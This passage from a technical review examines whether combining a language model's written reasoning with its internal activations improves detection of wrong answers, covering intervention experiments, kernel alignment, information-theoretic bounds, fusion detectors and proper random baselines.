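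This explanation is convincing for Yuan and colleagues' blends. An even mixture of two activations reduced the 3B model's accuracy to 0%, while full replacement, which inserts activations that the model did produce, left it at 35%, so the mixing itself seems to have caused much of the drop. The explanation is less convincing for the mild steering, which left accuracy close to where it started. For the steering, the more serious doubt is whether one direction was enough.

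Repairing an answer is also a harder test than changing it. If a model has multiplied two numbers wrongly, removing its internal signal of the error does not supply the right product. The failed repairs are good evidence that intervening on the error direction is not a convenient way to improve answers, but they do not show whether the model uses the information in that direction.

### What a positive result would need

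Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) provide a useful template for a positive result in *Decodability is Not Causality*, although they studied a probe for truth rather than reasoning errors. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give incorrect answers about whether statements were true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them.

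Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Every output was still a valid "true" or "false", and removing the shared features reduced the activations' length by only about 6%. The order of the three groups was the same on statements not used in the ranking.

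The flips did not make the model more accurate. In one test, 86 of 90 went from "true" to "false", regardless of which answer was correct. Someone who counted only corrected answers could have concluded that these features had no effect. The random features are a weak control because most of them are probably inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Jiang's controls included a stricter one, random directions with about as much variance as the probe's direction.

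To test whether the structure shared by written reasoning and activations affects the answer, an analyst could identify the part of the activations that a text encoding predicts on unseen questions. The analyst would then replace this part with the corresponding part from another solution to the same question that reached a different answer. The written text should stay fixed, because otherwise the altered activations would change the words that follow, and those words could themselves change the answer.

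*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that strong evidence comes from a pattern of interventions rather than a single one. Here, the pattern would have four parts:

- Inserting the shared part moves the answer towards that of the other solution.
- Erasing the shared part changes answers, and a retrained probe confirms that the information has gone.
- Replacing random parts of the same size and variance has much less effect, while outputs remain coherent and activations stay within their usual range.
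- The effects hold on new questions, at layers the analyst chose beforehand.

The direction in which the answer changes matters most. If the shared structure affects the answer, then inserting activations from a solution that says "15 − 4 = 12" while the fixed text says "15 − 4 = 11" should make the model answer 12. If the model makes more mistakes without answering 12 more often, the intervention may only have disrupted the computation.

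## Prediction experiments: combining written reasoning with activations

An error detector can use information in the activations even if the model does not. Whether it improves on a detector that uses only the written reasoning depends on how well each of these two views predicts errors and how similar they are. Kernel alignment, an older method for combining views, includes both factors in one formula.

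### Weighting views to match the labels

CKA can compare a view with labels as well as with another view. We can label each answer 1 if it is wrong and −1 if it is right, then compute the centred Gram matrix of that column. The CKA between the labels and the activations measures how closely the activations' arrangement follows the division into right and wrong answers. Cristianini and colleagues introduced an uncentred version of this measure in 2001. In 2012, Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh used a centred version to combine views by adding their Gram matrices, choosing non-negative weights so that the sum matches the labels as closely as possible.

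Let a₁ and a₂ be the alignments of two views with the labels, and let s be their similarity to each other. With each centred Gram matrix scaled to length 1, the best weights are proportional to a₁ − sa₂ and a₂ − sa₁, and the weighted sum has an alignment of

√((a₁² + a₂² − 2sa₁a₂) / (1 − s²)).

The method drops any view whose weight would be negative. The table shows three cases in which the activations have an alignment of 0.6 with the labels.

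| Text's alignment with the labels | Similarity of text and activations | Best combined alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0 (noise) | 0 | 0.60 |

When the text is useful, low similarity to the activations helps. At a similarity of 0.8, the activations already contain nearly all of the text's information about the labels, and the text's weight is a tenth of the activations' weight. Low similarity alone does not predict a gain, since the noise view is even less similar to the activations and adds nothing.

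High similarity is also ambiguous, since two views may be similar mainly because both predict errors well. If each view has an alignment of 0.9 with the labels, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62, because both are close to the same label matrix.

Combining the views can also improve alignment without improving detection. Adding weighted Gram matrices is equivalent to multiplying each view by a constant and placing their columns side by side, which is a simple form of early fusion. Suppose the activations and the text share a column that marks wrong answers perfectly, and each also has an equally large, unrelated column. Each view has an alignment of 0.71 with the labels, and the best combination reaches 0.82. But a linear probe on either view alone already identifies wrong answers perfectly, so combining them cannot improve detection.

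The method can also miss a large gain. For example, the activations might record the result a model computed, while the text records the result it wrote. Suppose each result is 11 or 12 equally often, independently of the other, and the answer is wrong exactly when they differ. The two views together then predict errors perfectly, although neither is better than chance alone. But all three alignments are 0, and so is the alignment of any weighted sum. Only a detector that compares the two views for each answer can find this pattern.

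### A bound on what activations add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, approach the question without choosing a fusion method. They compare two ideal monitors. One reads the question Q and the written reasoning W, and the other also reads the activations Z. Both predict some property Y of the output, such as whether the answer is wrong. If A is the share of correct predictions, then

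0 ≤ A(Q, W, Z) − A(Q, W) ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | Q, W)).

I(Y; Z | Q, W) is the mutual information between the errors and the activations, given the question and the reasoning, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). The proof assumes that Y depends on the reasoning and activations only through the output, which is reasonable for wrong answers. It also assumes that both monitors know the true probabilities and have unlimited capacity.

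The bound can be far above the real gain. Suppose that, judging from the text, every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the activations separate the answers into two equal groups with chances of 10% and 30%. The activations supply about 0.032 nats of information, so the bound allows accuracy to rise by 25 percentage points. Accuracy does not rise, because "right" is still the best guess for every answer. However, AUROC, which most detection studies report and which the bound does not cover, rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

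The question and the written tokens determine a language model's activations up to the end of the reasoning, as explained earlier, so the mutual information is 0 for those activations. Any gain in practice from combining the text with the activations comes from the limits of real detectors.

Anwar and colleagues allow for such limits when they compare monitors of written reasoning with monitors of the final output. The output contains everything relevant to Y, but a limited monitor may do better with the reasoning if the written steps make the same facts easier to extract. Activations could help in a similar way, because the model has already done computation that a text classifier would have to repeat.

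### A detector that uses both

Song and colleagues built a detector that combines activations with written reasoning and tested it on two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat. It prompts the model in three ways:

- The model answers the question directly.
- The model answers the question again with step-by-step reasoning.
- The model sees its direct answer and guesses what the question was. A poorly grounded answer should lead to a different question.

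The detector splits the reasoning into steps and embeds each one with the model under test, which makes the two views similar for the reason given earlier. A small transformer condenses these embeddings into a single vector. An attention layer processes an embedding of the original question together with the activations from the direct answer and the guessed question.

The detector then multiplies the reasoning vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from these internal signals, so it can give less weight to reasoning that seems unreliable. Next, cross-attention uses the internal signals to determine how much weight each part of the reasoning receives. A final classifier predicts whether the answer is a hallucination, meaning plausible but false.

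The published equations reduce the written reasoning to one vector before cross-attention. A single vector always receives a weight of 1, so cross-attention, as written, cannot weight some parts of the reasoning more than others. However, an example in the paper shows different weights for individual words, so the software probably keeps more of the reasoning than the equations show.

The written reasoning also comes from a separate attempt at the question. The answer under test appears to be the model's direct answer, given without reasoning. The detector can therefore check whether the two attempts agree, which is informative even without activations. Two of the comparison methods, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, also rely on agreement between sampled answers.

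The benchmarks cover popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Two other language models labelled the answers, and human experts settled disagreements. The table shows AUROC × 100. SAPLMA and HaloScope use activations, while V-STaR checks written reasoning.

| Detector | Qwen: TruthfulQA | Qwen: TriviaQA | Qwen: GSM8K | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: GSM8K |
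|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 59.66 ± 1.69 | 62.36 ± 1.38 | 59.72 ± 1.91 | 57.41 ± 1.71 | 60.32 ± 1.83 | 58.64 ± 2.02 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 55.08 ± 1.15 | 74.65 ± 0.92 | 67.98 ± 1.28 | 52.95 ± 1.20 | 73.22 ± 1.01 | 62.36 ± 1.35 |
| Semantic entropy | 64.72 ± 1.26 | 75.68 ± 0.88 | 58.36 ± 1.46 | 62.17 ± 1.32 | 73.65 ± 0.77 | 57.46 ± 1.53 |
| V-STaR | 63.91 ± 0.93 | 71.09 ± 1.15 | 76.55 ± 1.21 | 61.28 ± 1.12 | 68.83 ± 1.33 | 74.38 ± 1.25 |
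| HaloScope | 79.31 ± 2.33 | 81.52 ± 2.08 | 70.36 ± 2.46 | 78.64 ± 2.25 | 77.40 ± 1.98 | 65.79 ± 2.31 |
| Combined | 84.03 ± 1.69 | 85.68 ± 1.71 | 79.15 ± 1.68 | 82.42 ± 1.63 | 79.46 ± 1.87 | 76.83 ± 2.06 |

The combined detector beats the best alternative in all six columns, by 2.06 to 4.72 points. Its most useful property may be its consistency, since the two kinds of detector have opposite weaknesses, as noted earlier, and a user may not know which kind of question to expect.

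Song and colleagues don't define their ± values, and the strength of the evidence depends on what they are. If they are standard errors and the methods' scores vary independently, the gains are 0.8 to 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, and none would pass a conventional 5% test. If they are standard deviations over five runs, the ratios are 1.7 to 3.7, and four of the six gains would pass. All six differences are gains, which makes it less likely that chance explains all of them.

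The comparison also gives the combined detector some advantages. It trains on labelled answers, whereas HaloScope was designed to learn from unlabelled ones. The detector worked best with activations from layer 24 and text generated at a temperature (degree of randomness) of 0.8. The main tests all used that temperature, and the paper describes no separate validation set for choosing the layer or temperature.

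In ablations, removing any one of the activations, the written reasoning or the reverse question lowered the scores. On TruthfulQA, the full detector scored 4.12 points above its best component. This supports the claim that the parts work better together, but removing a part also removes a generated text or some of the network, which could account for some of the drop.

Song and colleagues present their method as a way to align the two views, but they report no similarity score before or after the alignment. They also do not test a plain classifier on the concatenated vectors, so the gain could come from using more inputs rather than from how the detector combines them.

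### Correcting another detector's mistakes

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, compare several forms of fusion. Their detectors use four internal signals from Qwen3.5-9B and no written reasoning:

- The activations at layer 17.
- The probabilities of the tokens in the answer.
- The size and effect of each layer's contribution.
- The pattern of attention between the question, the answer and any supporting passage.

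The model answered factual questions directly, either from memory or with a passage. Liu and colleagues trained the detectors on 30,000 questions that require several facts, then tested them on 1,500 more of the same kind and on three datasets of simpler questions not used in training.

To measure how much the detectors' errors overlap, Liu and colleagues set each detector to flag as many answers as were actually wrong, then counted how many of one detector's mistakes another got right. The detectors using weaker signals were right on between a third and a half of the answers the activation detector got wrong, which Liu and colleagues interpret as evidence that the signals are complementary.

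If a detector flags exactly as many answers as are wrong, the number of right answers it flags equals the number of wrong answers it misses. A random detector that flags a share f of all answers would, on average, pass 1 − f of those right answers and catch f of those wrong ones. Because the two groups are the same size, it would correct half of the first detector's mistakes on average. The number of corrected mistakes therefore can't distinguish a complementary signal from noise.

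The fusion results are better evidence. Early fusion stacks all four signals at every token and trains one network on them. Late fusion trains a separate network for each signal, and a small final network combines their outputs. Selected fusion draws on 15 networks, one for each possible combination of signals, and adds them one at a time until the AUROC on validation data stops rising by more than 0.0005. The table gives the AUROC for answers from memory.

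| Detector | Familiar kind of question | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| The other three signals | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| Early fusion | 0.839 | 0.913 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| Late fusion, four networks | 0.837 | 0.912 | 0.785 | 0.853 |
| Late fusion, all 15 networks | 0.841 | 0.922 | 0.815 | 0.875 |
| Selected fusion, three networks | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |

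On the familiar kind of question, the other three signals did almost as well as the activations, and combining them with the activations added only 0.005. The gain should have been much larger if the two sets of signals had carried largely separate information.

Late fusion of the four networks did worse than the activations alone on all three unfamiliar datasets. The final network may have learned weights that suited only the training questions. Selected fusion avoided this. All three of its networks include the activations, so it combines early and late fusion.

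The selected detector's largest gains over the activations were on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. These gains were about 0.02, whether the model answered from memory or with a passage, and were statistically significant. With a passage, the gain on the familiar kind of question was only 0.003 and could easily be chance. An analyst who tests fusion only on data like the training set might therefore miss its main benefit.

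When Liu and colleagues replaced the activations in a trained network with their average, between a fifth and two-thirds of its decisions changed. Replacing any other signal with its average changed only a few percent, mostly where the rest of the network was nearly undecided.

They also trained classifiers on text alone: the question, the answer and, if there was one, the passage. These classifiers scored within a few points of the internal detector on familiar questions but fell further behind on the hardest unfamiliar datasets. When a passage was included, a text encoder trained for the task scored in the low 0.60s on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, while the internal detector scored 0.90 and 0.93. The text included no written reasoning, and they did not combine these classifiers with the internal signals.

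A fusion method will look better than it is if the single-view detectors it is compared with are poorly trained. SAPLMA scored 0.84 on TriviaQA in these tests when the model answered from memory, compared with 0.62 for Qwen2.5-7B in Song and colleagues' tests. The models and training data differ, which may explain the gap.

### Errors that only the probe catches

A probe may seem to add information when it mostly repeats a simpler signal. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tests for this using the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its most likely next token. The probe predicts the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

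In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.51. Controlling for confidence and the length of the activation vector reduced it to 0.29. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the correlation on average. At the probe's best layer in GPT-2, a correlation of 0.14 remained after also controlling for a predictor trained on the final layer's activations, so part of the probe's signal was absent from the output side.

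CKA would hardly register this remaining signal, because the probe's direction in GPT-2 is almost perpendicular to the largest component of the activations (cosine 0.002). The signal's strength also differs between models of the same size. After the controls, the correlation was 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.09 for Llama 3.2 3B, so a fusion gain found in one model may be absent in another.

Carmichael also measures exclusive catches, the share of all errors that the probe flags but confidence does not. An error here is a token with above-median loss. Each detector flags the same share of tokens.

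| Model | Correlation after controls | Exclusive catches, 10% flagged | Exclusive catches, 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.288 | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 8.4% | 11.6% |

These percentages also need a chance baseline. If confidence catches a share r of the errors, a random detector that flags a share f of tokens will catch a further share f(1 − r) of them. For GPT-2, Carmichael gives baselines of 8.1% when each detector flags 10% of tokens and 13.0% when each flags 20%. The probe therefore beats a random detector by only 2.7 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively.

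The same problem affects a more striking result. Carmichael applied probes trained on Wikipedia text to three question-answering tasks without retraining. With 20% of answers flagged, the probes caught 10.9% to 13.4% of errors, or about one in eight, that confidence missed in seven of nine combinations of model and task. If confidence caught 37.5% of the errors, flagging 20% of answers at random would catch a fifth of the remaining 62.5%, which is also one in eight of all errors. Carmichael acknowledges having no random baseline for these tasks. On fluent false statements, the probes performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57.

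Counting exclusive catches also ignores the extra answers flagged when detectors are combined. Two detectors that each flag 20% of answers may together flag 35%. A fair test compares the pair with confidence alone when it also flags 35%.

### Error overlap and the gain from fusion

Late fusion helps less when the detectors' errors overlap, as a simple model shows. Suppose each detector's scores for right answers and for wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread and with means d standard deviations apart. Let ρ be the correlation between the two detectors' scores among answers of the same kind, right or wrong. When ρ is high, the same answers tend to mislead both detectors. Averaging the scores of two equally good detectors multiplies d by √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

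If each detector has an AUROC of 0.80, the average reaches 0.88 when ρ is 0, 0.83 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.81 when ρ is 0.9. For unequal detectors, the best weighted combination has

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²).

This has the same form as the kernel alignment formula, with the correlation between detectors in place of the similarity between views. That correlation and similarity can differ widely. Suppose both views contain the same imperfect error signal, and each also has an unrelated column with twice the variance. Their CKA is 0.20, but detectors trained on them would ideally rely on the same signal and make the same mistakes, so fusion would gain nothing despite the low similarity.

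Conversely, a view can help because it resembles the other one. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.80, but its score also rises with the length of the solution, whether or not the answer is right. A score from the text reflects length but carries no information about errors. If the two scores have a ρ of 0.8, subtracting a suitable multiple of the text score raises the AUROC to 0.92. Kernel alignment can't assign negative weights, so it would give this text view no weight.

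Unlike Song and colleagues' study, *Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space* (Tran, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compares simple and learned fusion. It combines two image encoders for chest X-rays, RAD-DINO and BioViL-T. RAD-DINO learned from images alone, and BioViL-T learned from images and radiologists' reports. The data covered 211,130 examinations, and the detectors predicted 14 labels, such as fluid around the lungs.

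| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| BioViL-T | 0.805 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.827 |
| Early fusion (columns side by side) | 0.837 |
| Learned fusion | 0.840 |

Placing the columns side by side gave about three-quarters of the total improvement over RAD-DINO. Learned fusion added another 0.0035 by refining each encoder's output and the combined columns with additional networks, then averaging the three sets of predictions. This gain was consistent across five training runs and when Tran and colleagues resampled patients, but it is no larger than the smallest difference they considered meaningful.

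The two encoders process the same image, so these figures don't indicate how much combining written reasoning with activations would help. They do show why a complicated fusion method should be compared with a simple one. If the best single encoder had been the only baseline, the whole 0.013 improvement would have seemed to come from learned fusion.

### Testing fusion step by step

An analyst who wants to know whether fusion helps should first divide the data by question, so that solutions to one question never appear in both the training and test sets. The choice of layer, pooling method and text encoder should depend only on validation data. The comparison can then proceed in four steps:

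1. **Single views.** Train the best possible detector on each view, along with simple ones that use only the question, the length of the solution or the model's confidence. At least one text detector should be able to check arithmetic, for example a language model that reads the reasoning and looks for mistakes.
2. **Error overlap.** Compute the correlation between the detectors' scores separately for right and wrong answers. Report error consistency as well, and compare any count of corrected mistakes with what a random detector would achieve.
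3. **Simple fusion.** Average the two scores after putting them on the same scale, and fit a logistic regression to both. Separately, scale the two views to equal variance, place their columns side by side and train one classifier.
4. **Learned fusion.** Try gates or cross-attention only now, with the same labels and generated texts and a similar amount of tuning.

A useful control is to retrain the fused detector after replacing each solution's text with text from another solution to the same question. If the gain remains, it comes from the question, from habits shared by the solutions or from the larger classifier. If the gain disappears, the detector was using details of the particular solution.

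Small test sets can't reliably show a small difference between two detectors. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. Testing both detectors on the same answers reduces the standard error of their difference, perhaps to 0.013 if their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8 across samples. A gain of 0.02, about the size that Liu and colleagues found on unfamiliar questions, would still be hard to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.004. These figures assume independent answers, so if there are several answers per question, the analyst should estimate the error by resampling whole questions.

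The final test should include at least one dataset that differs from the training data. A gain there is more valuable in practice and less likely to reflect quirks of the training questions.

Even a careful comparison of this kind yields only one similarity score and one gain, so testing whether CKA predicts the gain from fusion requires many pairs of views from different models, layers, text encoders and tasks. The analyst could then predict the gain from the single-view AUROCs, with and without CKA, and check whether including CKA improves the predictions for models left out of the fitting. Whole models are left out because layers of the same model are too alike to count as separate evidence.
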